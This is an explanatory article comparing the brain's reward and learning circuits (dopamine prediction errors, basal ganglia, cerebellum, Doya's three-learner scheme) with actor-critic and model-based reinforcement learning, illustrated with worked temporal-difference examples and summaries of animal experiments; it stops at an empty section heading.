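# The brain's learning and reward circuits compared with actor-critic and model-based reinforcement learning

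## The terms of reinforcement learning and the parts of the brain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some of its basic methods grew out of the psychology of animal learning, and since the 1990s neuroscientists have used its equations to describe how mammals learn from reward. The best-known link is between an error term in those equations and the firing of cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that changes how other brain cells respond and learn. Researchers have also proposed which brain structures may store habits, estimate future reward or predict what happens next. Engineers have built agents such as MuZero and Dreamer, which learn a model of their surroundings and use it to learn or choose actions, so researchers can now compare the brain with complete working systems.

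### States, actions and rewards

A reinforcement-learning problem has an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning whatever information it has about its situation. It takes an action, and the environment supplies a new state and a reward, which is a single number, positive or negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the field's usual letters, s for state, a for action and r for reward.

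For example, an office worker goes out for lunch every day. The street door of her building, the street outside and the counter of a noodle bar are states. Her actions at the door are turning left, towards the noodle bar, and turning right, towards a bakery. Eating the noodles brings a reward of, say, 10.

A learner's policy (π) is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. Researchers use "actor" for both the policy and the part of a system that holds it. The reward function is whatever computes the reward. The learner does not learn this function and cannot change it at will, so the theory counts it as part of the environment, even in an animal, where the machinery that computes the reward is inside the body.

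Reward differs from value. Standing at the counter before the food arrives brings no reward, but it has high value because a meal nearly always follows. The value function (V) is a learned estimate of the future reward that the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. It is also called the critic.

Future reward needs a definition, since a meal now and a meal next month should hardly count the same. The usual one adds up all the coming rewards after shrinking each according to its delay:

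r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Ten extra steps cut a reward to about 35% of its size when γ = 0.9, and to about 90% when γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward.

### The temporal-difference error

The agent could learn values by waiting until everything has played out and then comparing the total with its estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker. It corrects each estimate one step later, using the estimate for the state that follows:

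δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The reward r is what the agent has just received, and γV(next) is what it now expects from the new state, discounted by one step. Their sum is a new estimate of the old state's value. It is usually better than the earlier estimate, V(now), because it includes a step of real experience. The error δ is the new estimate minus the earlier one, so it is positive when things have turned out better than expected and negative when they have turned out worse. The agent then adds αδ to V(now), where α is a learning rate such as 0.5, to move it a fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

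Suppose the office worker starts with every value at zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. On the first day her estimates don't change until she eats. Then δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the counter rises to 5. On the second day there is an error before any food arrives. Walking up to the counter gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of the street to 2.25. On the third day, turning left at the door also produces an error, with a δ of about 2. After many lunches the values settle at 10 for the counter, 9 for the street and 8.1 for the door, and each step produces an error of zero. If the kitchen is then shut one day, she gets δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 at the counter.

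Neuroscientists more often use the broader term reward prediction error (RPE), meaning any difference between the reward or value obtained and the value expected. An RPE can simply be the difference in value between today's meal and the meal expected. The temporal-difference (TD) error is an RPE that also includes changes in expectation along the way, so news about a reward can produce an error well before the reward arrives.

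### One error, two learners

In an actor-critic system, the same δ trains both the critic and the actor. The critic uses it to correct the value of the state just left. The actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took in that state if δ is positive, and less likely if δ is negative.

On the third day of the example, a positive error follows the left turn at the door, so the worker becomes more likely to turn left, even though the food is still minutes away. Without the critic, the actor would get no signal until the meal, and would then need some way to determine which of the worker's many actions that noon had led to it.

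The critic learns to bring the prediction error, δ, to zero, while the actor shifts towards actions that make δ positive. The critic's rule requires a record of only the recent states, while the actor's also requires the actions taken in them. Because the critic estimates value under the current policy, its target changes whenever the actor does.

### Model-free and model-based choice

Everything described so far is model-free. The worker turns left because she has a strong stored tendency to do so, and she need not foresee the noodles. A model-based learner works out what each action would lead to, using a world model, which is a learned predictor of what will happen next given the present state and an action.

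The difference shows when circumstances change. On the way down to the street, a colleague tells her that the noodle bar's kitchen has flooded. If her choice is purely model-free, the news doesn't change the stored numbers, and she turns left. At the counter she gets the error of −10, and the counter's value drops to 5. The street's value drops the next day, but a negative error doesn't follow the turn at the door until the third wasted trip. If her choice is model-based, she works out before leaving that left leads to a closed kitchen and right to a sandwich worth perhaps 6, so she turns right on the first day.

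Looking ahead with a model is flexible, but it takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value, and a wrong model gives wrong answers. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, for instance by looking a few steps ahead with a model and then using a learned value function to estimate the value of the state where each imagined path ends.

Psychologists have tested rats for the same difference. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and paired the pellets with an injection that causes nausea, until the rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered food. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed far less from the start. They had never been sick after pressing a lever, so they seem to have combined the knowledge that the lever gives pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. Rats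 that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing much as before. The usual interpretation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the first group was planning and the second had formed a habit.

### The brain's parts and the main loop

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its rear areas deal largely with the senses, and its frontal areas with planning and movement. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei (clusters of neurons), lie deep beneath it. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia* describes them as the bridge between the cortex and the motor networks of the brainstem. The input structure of the basal ganglia is the striatum, which receives connections from nearly the whole cortex. The upper, outer part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, connects mainly with motor areas. The lower part, called the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens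 and connects with frontal areas concerned with goals and their worth.

From the striatum, signals pass through the output nuclei of the basal ganglia to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and from there back to the frontal cortex. The principal neurons inside the basal ganglia are inhibitory, so the loop works largely by releasing brakes:

1. Neurons in the cortex excite neurons in the striatum.
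2. On the direct pathway, the striatal neurons inhibit the output nuclei, which are the inner segment of the globus pallidus and a part of the substantia nigra called the pars reticulata.
3. The output nuclei fire steadily at rest and so hold the thalamus back. When the striatum quiets them, this hold weakens.
4. The thalamus, now freer to fire, excites the frontal cortex.

An indirect pathway also passes through the outer segment of the globus pallidus. This extra inhibitory link reverses the direct pathway's effect, so activity on the indirect pathway tends to maintain the basal ganglia's inhibitory output. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience therefore labels the direct pathway "Go" and the indirect pathway "No". Many of these loops run in parallel, each serving its own region of cortex. They narrow sharply between the striatum and the output nuclei. In the rat, each hemisphere has about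 2.8 million neurons in the striatum but only about 30,000 in the output nuclei.

The basal ganglia also send signals down to the motor centres of the brainstem, and this route can control much of an animal's movement without the loop through the cortex. Animals that have lost the entire cortex still have fine control of movement. The lamprey, a jawless fish with very little cortex, has essentially the same basal ganglia as a rodent or a monkey.

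The dopamine neurons most relevant here are in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, in two neighbouring clusters, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the pars compacta of the substantia nigra. (Another part of the substantia nigra, the pars reticulata, is one of the loop's output nuclei.) Each dopamine neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its signals, branches widely and makes roughly 500,000 contacts, most densely in the striatum. This layout is suitable for sending one error signal to many learning sites. In the standard actor-critic proposal, these neurons deliver δ, the ventral striatum helps to supply the critic's values, and the dorsal striatum is the actor.

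The hippocampus and the cerebellum lie outside this loop. The hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, exchanges signals with much of the cortex and is essential for memories of events and places. The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, behind the brainstem. It receives signals from the cortex through the brainstem and sends signals back through the thalamus. Most researchers think it rapidly adjusts movements already under way.

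The hypothalamus, a small region just below the thalamus, monitors the state of the body, including hunger, thirst and temperature, and acts on it through hormones and connections to the brainstem. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It contains circuits for breathing, swallowing and other basic behaviour, and receives signals from the tongue and the internal organs. Both regions connect to the dopamine neurons, so they are natural places to look for an animal's reward function.

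### What a correspondence can mean

A brain and a program can match in more than one respect. In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, separated questions about any information-processing system into three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and the quantities it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Niv and Langdon (2016) note in *Reinforcement learning with Marr* that many scientists consider reinforcement learning the model case of this scheme, because it offers a problem (get the most reward), algorithms that solve it, and brain signals that resemble the terms of those algorithms. Niv and Langdon also find open questions at every level.

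Showing that the brain solves the same problem as a reinforcement learning algorithm does not show that it uses that algorithm. A second office worker might update nothing until she has eaten, then correct the value of every state on her route using the reward she got. After enough lunches she holds the same values as the first worker, 10, 9 and 8.1, and turns left just as reliably, so an observer who sees only their settled habits cannot tell them apart. The two differ while they are learning. After one meal, the second worker has raised the values of the counter, the street and the door, while the first has raised only the counter's.

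Dopamine neurons often fire in a pattern that resembles a TD error, but that pattern can fit more than one algorithm. In *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) point out that some predictions of TD learning conflict with experimental results. They also object that earlier versions of the theory gave every stimulus its own fixed set of internal time-markers, an assumption that does not scale to the number of stimuli an animal meets. Their alternative, FLEX, also accounts for error-like dopamine activity, but it assumes that the brain learns its representation of time.

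An algorithm also does not determine which circuit implements it. A laptop can compute δ in one line of code, but a brain has to combine signals for reward, the new value and the old value. The subtraction might happen in the dopamine neurons or in cells that send them input. A recording of the result does not show which, so experimenters have to trace the inputs and silence or stimulate particular cells to find out.

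The inference also fails in the other direction, as in the case of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain. It has neurons that seem to represent the state, others that predict value, and dopamine neurons that carry reward. The 2024 article *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* grants that all the ingredients of reinforcement learning appear to be there. However, experiments on this circuit have mostly presented isolated pairs of stimulus and reward, in which the animal's action doesn't affect what it encounters next. They show an insect learning to predict an immediate reward, but they cannot settle whether the circuit also learns to maximise reward over the long run, which is the problem that defines reinforcement learning.

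Researchers who work at different levels may therefore misunderstand one another. Love (2015) observes in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that a scientist's preferred level of analysis even determines what counts as evidence. Niv and Langdon recommend that researchers take ideas from other levels and rely less on findings at one level to constrain theories at another.

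## Doya's proposal: cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex as three kinds of learner

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists thought the cerebellum and the basal ganglia were for controlling movement. Evidence then built up that both also take part in other tasks; parts of the cerebellum, for example, become active during mental arithmetic. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, responded in *What are the computations of the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the cerebral cortex?* (1999) by classifying these structures and the cortex according to how they learn, whatever the task. He proposed that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning and the cortex in unsupervised learning.

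### Three teaching signals

The three kinds of learning differ in the signal that guides them. Suppose the office worker reaches for a glass at the noodle bar, and her hand lands three centimetres too far right and one centimetre short. A supervised learner receives this error as a vector, with a number for each direction, so it can correct both at once. A reinforcement learner receives a single number, perhaps a reward of zero because she got no water. It has to try variations of the movement and keep those that turn out better than expected. An unsupervised learner receives no feedback on the reach, but it can learn from seeing many glasses which shapes and reflections occur together, and so form a compact description of a glass.

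In the simplest versions that Doya gives, each learner changes the strength of a connection between an input and an output as follows:

| Structure | Kind of learning | Teaching signal | Change in the connection is proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Supervised | Error vector (target minus output, for each output) | error of that output × input |
| Basal ganglia (actor) | Reinforcement | TD error, δ (one number) | δ × departure from the usual output × input |
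| Cortex | Unsupervised | None | output × input, minus a decay term |

The actor's rule uses the "departure from the usual output" to determine what to change. If the hand went further left than usual and δ was positive, the connections that were active at the time change so that the hand goes further left next time. The critic's rule is δ × input, without this term.

For the basal ganglia, Doya relies on the finding that the firing of dopamine neurons resembles a TD error, and on experiments with connections from cortex to striatum. These connections tend to weaken when the cells on both sides are active together, but they strengthen if a burst of dopamine arrives as well. He also adopts an earlier suggestion that patches of the striatum called striosomes are the critic and the matrix surrounding them is the actor. The striosomes send signals to the dopamine neurons, and the matrix sends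 signals to the output nuclei. This division between actor and critic differs from the one between dorsal and ventral striatum.

The evidence on the cortex is less direct. Its neurons are densely interconnected, and their connections follow a roughly Hebbian rule: they strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together and weaken when only the sending cell is active. Experience also shapes what cortical neurons respond to. Kittens that see only vertical stripes early in life grow up with few visual neurons tuned to horizontal stripes. Such findings show that the cortex can learn from the statistics of its input, but they don't rule out that it also uses a teaching signal.

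### How climbing fibres could teach the cerebellum

The cerebellum is the best-tested part of the scheme. Its main computing cells, the Purkinje cells, receive two very different kinds of input. One begins with mossy fibres, which carry information about the senses and about commands on their way to the muscles. The mossy fibres excite granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the brain, whose axons, called parallel fibres, run to the Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 of them.

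The other input is a single climbing fibre from the inferior olive, a nucleus in the brainstem. Parallel fibres drive a Purkinje cell's ordinary "simple spikes". An impulse in the climbing fibre produces a distinctive burst called a complex spike. Complex spikes usually occur only a few times a second, which is too rarely to control a movement from moment to moment but would suit an occasional correction.

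David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the climbing fibre teaches the Purkinje cell which parallel-fibre inputs to respond to. In 1982 Masao Ito and colleagues found a mechanism that could do this. When parallel fibres and the climbing fibre are active together, the parallel fibres' connections to the Purkinje cell weaken, an effect called long-term depression. *Unsupervised nonmotor learning in the human cerebellum* (2026) points out that keeping the two inputs separate also lets the error drive learning without corrupting the information about the current state.

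Recordings from climbing fibres also fit the idea. During eye movements, their activity corresponds best to the slip of the image across the retina, which is the error the eyes need to correct. During reaching, it relates to errors in the movement, particularly near the end.

### The eyeblink test

In eyeblink conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a light or tone and, a fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at the animal's eye. After hundreds of trials the animal closes its eye before the puff arrives. The theory explains this in a few steps:

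1. The light or tone activates a particular set of parallel fibres.
2. The puff activates climbing fibres to the part of the cerebellum that controls the eyelid, and the connections from those parallel fibres weaken.
3. After many pairings, the light or tone alone makes the Purkinje cells pause.
4. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, the cerebellum's output, so the pause frees the nuclei to trigger a blink.

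Work on rabbits in the 1980s established that the animals need the cerebellum for this. According to the review *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states*, damage to the interpositus, one of the deep cerebellar nuclei, on both sides prevented untrained rabbits from learning the blink and abolished it in trained ones. In *Cerebellar interpositus nucleus exhibits time-dependent errors and predictive responses*, Parras, Delgado-García and colleagues (2024) recorded from the same nucleus in rabbits and found that its error signals shrank over the training sessions, while its firing before the puff increased.

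Lesions cannot isolate the climbing fibres, however, because damage to the inferior olive, where the fibres begin, disturbs the whole circuit. In *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024) therefore used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to laser light. They showed mice a white light and then stimulated the climbing fibres in place of the puff. The stimulation caused almost no blink of its own, yet the mice gradually learned to blink at the white light. Seven mice with the standard dose of the light-sensitive protein and four with a lower dose ended up making many more learned blinks than two control mice without the protein. When the researchers moved the stimulation from 300 to 500 milliseconds after the white light came on, the learned blinks came later too.

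Silencing the climbing fibres at the right moment completely blocked learning. In some mice, the light-sensitive protein unintentionally made complex spikes slightly less likely even without the laser, and these mice could not learn from a real puff. Stimulating Purkinje cells directly also produced learning, which supports a rival theory that simple spikes can act as the teaching signal. But the timing of the learned blink depended on when the stimulation started, not on whether simple spikes increased or decreased. Silva and colleagues conclude that climbing fibres, and the complex spikes they cause, are essential for this kind of learning.

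Long-term depression may not be the only change that stores what the cerebellum learns. Doya noted a dispute over whether depression at these connections was the main mechanism, and biologists have since found many other forms of plasticity in the cerebellum.

### Prediction errors in the climbing fibres

Hull (2020), in *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, explains why eyeblink conditioning is so well suited to supervised learning. A fixed pathway runs from the eye to the climbing fibres, and the puff of air that activates it also triggers the blink that the animal needs to learn. The environment therefore supplies the correct response, which it does not do for a mouse that has to discover which lever movement brings water.

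Even in eyeblink conditioning, the climbing fibres carry more than a plain error. Hull describes recordings by Ohmae and Medina in which complex spikes were more likely after an unexpected puff than after an expected one, even on trials when the mouse had failed to blink. If the spikes signalled only that a puff had hit an open eye, they should have been equally likely in both cases. After training, complex spikes also followed the light, and they fell below their normal rate when the puff did not come. A TD error would show the same pattern, although here it would concern an unpleasant event.

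The match is not conclusive. The complex spikes came about 80 milliseconds after the light, regardless of the interval between the light and the puff. *Delayed Complex Spike Response Evoked by Conditioned Stimulus Encodes Movement Onset Time* (2019) attributes this delay to properties of the inferior olive and links the response to the start of the blink.

### Reward signals where the scheme had none

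Climbing fibres also respond to rewards. Heffley and Hull (2019), in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*, found signals that could predict reward in three regions of the lateral cerebellum in mice. Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019), in *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, showed monkeys a cue for the size of the reward they would get for an eye movement. Climbing-fibre activity rose after a cue for a large reward but not after one for a small reward. The size of the reward did not affect climbing-fibre activity when the reward arrived.

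These signals differ in part from those of dopamine neurons. In two mouse experiments that Hull reviews, complex spikes increased when an expected reward failed to arrive, whereas a TD error should become negative. The spikes seemed to signal surprise regardless of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. The review *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* (2026) likewise describes a mixture of signals related to prediction errors, unexpected rewards and omitted rewards. Some responses near a reward also do not reflect prediction. In *Cerebellar climbing fibers multiplex movement and reward signals* (2023), two well-trained mice showed more complex spikes after the reward arrived, when a prediction error should have been small.

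Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning*, tried to fit such signals into a supervised circuit. Seventeen mice learned to lick after one tone for a liquid reward and to hold back after another, when licking led to a 4.5-second timeout. The researchers fitted a reinforcement-learning model to 26,517 trials and compared its RPEs with climbing-fibre activity at 6,445 Purkinje cells. Two patterns of activity, one for each tone, varied inversely with the RPEs during learning. Hoang and colleagues suggest that groups of Purkinje cells act as separate actors for separate situations. However, the RPEs come from a model that was fitted to licking and treats each trial as a single moment, so the experiment cannot show a TD error changing within a trial.

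Granule cells, on the input side of the cerebellum, also carry reward information. Wagner and colleagues imaged them while mice pushed a lever for a reward. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, about 20% of the cells were active during the push and about 25% during the reward phases, but the experimenters could not fully separate the effects of reward from those of licking.

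In a preprint from the same line of work, *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, Filio, Otchere and colleagues (2026) removed the need for licking by training mice to push for dopamine delivered directly into the brain. Many granule cells stayed active until the dopamine came, and their activity stretched to fit a delay of one or two seconds. Most climbing fibres fired just after it arrived. Untrained mice that received climbing-fibre stimulation instead of dopamine also learned to make a modest number of pushes, so these fibres can reinforce a voluntary action as well as train a reflex.

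Doya's assumption that the cerebellum and basal ganglia have no direct connections and interact only through the cortex is no longer tenable. The review *The Forward Model* describes work by Carta and colleagues, who traced connections from the cerebellum to the VTA in mice and found that they are excitatory. The cerebellum can therefore influence the VTA's dopamine neurons, and through them the reward system's teaching signal.

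This connection makes evidence from patients harder to interpret. *Impaired reinforcement learning and coding of prediction errors* (Berlijn, Huvermann and colleagues, 2025) reports both impairments in people with cerebellar degeneration. They could arise because the cerebellum itself learns from reward, or because its degeneration deprives dopamine neurons of information they need.

Reward also affects learning in the cortex. When experimenters paired a tone with electrical stimulation of the VTA in rats, the area of auditory cortex that responds to that tone grew. Purely unsupervised learning would give more cortical space to whatever occurs often, but in these rats the space given to a tone also depended on whether it came with dopamine.

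### The three learners as one agent

Doya combined the three learners into complete systems. In the simplest, the cortex turns sensory input into a description of the current state, and the basal ganglia act as actor and critic. In a second, the cerebellum helps predict the state that would follow a possible action, and the critic evaluates that state before the body moves.

In the lunch example, the street door has a value of 8.1 and the street towards the noodle bar has a value of 9. Imagining a left turn gives a predicted δ of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, so turning left is as good as expected. If the street towards the bakery has a value of 5.4, imagining a right turn gives a predicted δ of 0.9 × 5.4 − 8.1, or about −3.2, and the worker rejects that turn.

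In Doya's scheme, the cerebellum can also learn to reproduce a solution directly once the larger network has found it, which is faster and leaves the rest of the brain free. In this role it resembles what an engineer would call a low-level controller, the part of a robot that turns "pick up the glass" into motor commands.

Doya compared these arrangements with brain-imaging studies. When people learned a sequence of button presses without noticing it, the most consistent activity was in the basal ganglia. When they searched for the right sequence by trial and error, activity was prominent in prefrontal and premotor areas, as would be expected from the predictive arrangement. But activity in a region is weak evidence about its learning rule. Doya also did not settle how the brain selects and connects the right modules for a new task.

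Doya's proposal matches current AI agents well for the actor and critic, but less closely for the world model. Doya put much of the predicting in the cerebellum, while many later accounts give it to the cortex. Dreamer's world model also combines features of what he treated as separate supervised and unsupervised learning. It learns partly by predicting its own next input, so it has a detailed error to correct, but no outside teacher supplies the answer. MuZero departs further from his scheme by training its model on rewards and values.

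### Learning rules, teaching signals or emphasis

Doya presented his division as one of learning algorithms, but his equations are more similar than the labels suggest. The critic's rule multiplies the TD error, δ, by the input, and the cerebellum's rule multiplies the error of an output by the input. A connection could follow the same rule in both cases, with only the source of the error changing. If a climbing fibre carried a TD error, a Purkinje cell could learn values without any new form of plasticity. AI agents show that sharing a learning method is practical, since engineers commonly train the world model, actor and critic by gradient descent and give each a different error to reduce.

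Teaching signals are a better basis for the division. Each Purkinje cell receives a single climbing fibre, so the inferior olive can send different corrections to different groups of cells, while each dopamine neuron spreads its signal over a large part of the striatum. This wiring favours detailed error signals in the cerebellum and a broad signal in the basal ganglia. It doesn't rule out reward signals in the cerebellum or the cortex, so the scheme is most defensible as a description of the main kind of learning in each region.

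An experiment that Hull lists as still to be done would help show how far the cerebellum departs from that emphasis. In TD learning, a cue that has come to predict a reward can itself train the response to an earlier cue. Climbing fibres respond to learned cues, but researchers have not yet shown that these responses can drive new learning in the cerebellum.

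## Dopamine as the critic's error signal

The strongest evidence that a brain computes a TD error comes from dopamine neurons. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had recorded from these neurons in monkeys for more than a decade when he and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the recordings with the equation for δ. They argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that most of the neurons fire as if they were signaling that error.

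### Three patterns in the monkey recordings

In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Its dopamine neurons responded in three ways:

- Early in training, they fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days of training, they fired a burst when the light came on and did not respond to the juice.
- When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired at the light as usual, then fell well below their resting rate at the moment when the juice would have come.

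The dopamine bursts last 100 to 200 milliseconds, according to the 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*. When the juice did not arrive, the pause in firing came more than a second after the light. No sight or sound marked that moment, so some part of the monkey's brain must have kept time.

Schultz and colleagues found the responses they describe in 55–80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded, though later work has found large differences among dopamine neurons. The responding cells fired in much the same way for a morsel of apple as for juice, and seldom for unpleasant events such as a puff of air on the hand. This is consistent with a signal that carries a single number for how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal that learned only from such a number might approach food when it was thirsty.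 The neurons also responded to new stimuli for the first few presentations, even when no reward followed.

### The error moves from the juice to the light

A small calculation gives the same three patterns. Suppose that a light comes on, a delay follows, and then juice worth 10 arrives. As in the lunch example, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and all values start at zero. The time before the light keeps a value close to zero, because the light comes rarely and without warning. The errors are then:

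| Trial | Light comes on | Delay begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, but no juice | 8.1 | 0 | −10 |

As in the noodle bar example, each error raises the value of the state just left, so on the next trial an error appears one step earlier. Once the values have settled at 9 for the light and 10 for the delay, only the light's appearance still produces an error, because nothing earlier predicts it.

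Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues assumed that a dopamine neuron's output is δ added to a resting rate. They also predicted that when two lights in a row precede the juice, the burst would move to the first light, and leaving out the second would cause a pause when it would normally appear.

To fit the timing of the pauses, the model has to represent how long ago the light came on. Schultz and colleagues used the fixed time-markers that Cone and colleagues' FLEX model later replaced, and gave each marker its own adjustable weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep such markers.

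Timing experiments also show that a TD model needs to track more than elapsed time. When juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again fired when it arrived, but they paused at the usual time only if the juice was late. The learner in the table would make an error of −10 at the usual time in both cases, because the delay still has a value of 10 after early juice. A TD account therefore has to assume that early juice changes the animal's state, so that the animal no longer expects more juice.

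### Blocking and unblocking

Recordings cannot show whether the bursts cause learning, but a phenomenon called blocking makes it possible to test this. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light is then added to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, even though food reliably follows it. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

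In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues supplied the missing error artificially. They trained rats for about two weeks to go to a port for sugar water during a sound. For the next four days, they added a flashing light to the sound and gave the same reward. In one group, a laser activated dopamine neurons in the VTA for one second each time the sugar arrived. One control group got the laser between trials. Another got it when the sugar arrived but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to the laser.

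A day later, Steinberg and colleagues presented the light alone, with no sugar and no laser. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had fired with the sugar spent more time in the port than either control group. They had learned about a cue that the others had mostly ignored. The effect was short-lived. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

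The same method worked against negative errors. When the researchers replaced the sugar with water, or gave nothing, control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar was due kept responding for longer, and part of the difference remained the next day without the laser. But their responses still fell below the original level. The stimulation may have been too weak to cancel the natural pause in dopamine firing, or other circuits may also suppress behaviour that no longer brings a reward.

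To check whether the laser had simply made the sugar more attractive, Steinberg and colleagues ran a separate test in which rats drank two flavours of sugar water, one paired with stimulation. The rats did not come to prefer the paired flavour. In the main experiment, rats spent extra time at the port only during the cue, so they had not merely come to like the port.

The rats may have learned that the light itself is valuable, or that it leads to sugar. The first fits the critic's rule, in which δ adds value to whatever came before, while the second is knowledge for a world model. The 2020 paper *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that support the second reading. Stimulating dopamine neurons led rats to associate cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not acquire value of their own. Unblocking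 is therefore good evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but weaker evidence that it trains only a critic.

Unblocking also doesn't test the step that distinguishes a TD error from simpler RPEs, in which the light's learned value produces its own error. Some evidence on this step comes from a monkey experiment described in the 2019 review. One picture came before juice, and another came before juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. The neurons developed a stronger response to the second picture, and the monkeys came to prefer it within 20 to 25 repetitions.

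### Building a TD error from artificial rewards

A natural reward triggers learning throughout the brain, so it is hard to tell which circuit produces the TD pattern. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a Harvard preprint, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the reward with a pulse of dopamine in one small region. To trace the circuit, they first trained mice with these pulses and then stimulated the striatum directly.

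In the first stage, mice smelled one of two odours for one second. Half a second after one of the odours, on 75% of trials, a laser stimulated the dopamine axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Nothing followed the other odour. The researchers adjusted the laser to release about as much dopamine as a drop of water does. Over days of training, all three patterns from the monkey recordings appeared in five mice: dopamine rose at the odour, fell when the expected stimulation did not come, and rose less for expected stimulation than for unexpected stimulation. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these patterns.

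The learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to an unexpected drop of water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the stimulation was too local, since it reached only one side of the brain, or that it lacked something that normally comes with a real reward. The second explanation would suggest that a pulse of dopamine is not the whole teaching signal, which might be why a pulse of natural size produced so little learning.

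The training also changed the striatum, where many neurons carry one of two types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. The D1 neurons came to respond more strongly to the odour that preceded stimulation, while the D2 neurons did not. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself. This is how a value signal should behave, since V predicts reward rather than responding to it.

### Seven patterns and a two-phase filter

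If D1 neurons supply V, dopamine neurons should respond to changes in D1 activity according to γV(next) − V(now). In the second stage, Campbell and colleagues tested this in untrained mice by driving the D1 neurons with seven patterns of laser pulses: one-second and two-second trains at 20 pulses a second, three-second trains at 5, 10 and 20 pulses a second, a ramp from 0 to 40 pulses a second, and a ramp from 40 to 0.

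The D1 neurons followed each pattern faithfully. The dopamine neurons did something else:

- At the start of a steady train, dopamine rose briefly, and at the end it dipped. Faster trains produced larger changes.
- The upward ramp caused a small rise and then a deep dip when it stopped.
- The downward ramp caused a large burst at the start, followed by a long period below baseline.
- During the steady part of a train, dopamine settled slightly below baseline, and lower still for faster trains.

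The last result distinguishes a TD error from a plain rate of change. When V stays constant, its rate of change is zero, but the TD error is γV − V, which is negative if γ is below 1. Waiting in a promising state without getting closer to the reward therefore produces a small negative error at every step. With V = 10 and γ = 0.9, for example, the error is −1 each time.

Campbell and colleagues described the whole transformation as a filter with two phases. The filter adds up recent D1 activity, giving a positive weight to the latest moments and a negative weight to those just before. When a train of pulses begins, only the positive phase has input, so dopamine rises. As the train continues, both phases have input, and the slightly larger negative phase outweighs the positive one. After the train ends, only the negative phase still has input, so dopamine dips. In continuous time, the TD part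 of this calculation is the rate of change of V plus ln(γ) × V, where ln(γ) is negative for any γ below 1.

This filter accounted for 81% of the variation in dopamine release in data not used for fitting, and for 69% of the variation in the firing of individual dopamine neurons. Removing the subtraction or fixing γ at 1 made the fit worse, and more complex models did not improve it.

The balance between the two phases also gives the discount factor, γ. Equal phases would mean γ = 1, and a larger negative phase means a smaller γ. Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for 53% of its immediate value and a reward two seconds away for 28%. An earlier study of mice waiting for rewards after a cue gave 0.56, though another estimate was about 0.9.

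D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, yet stimulating D1 neurons made dopamine neurons fire within 50 milliseconds. The D1 neurons probably inhibit other inhibitory cells, which then inhibit the dopamine neurons less. The subtraction must happen somewhere between D1 neurons firing and dopamine neurons firing, but the experiments do not identify which cells perform it.

### Silencing the value signal

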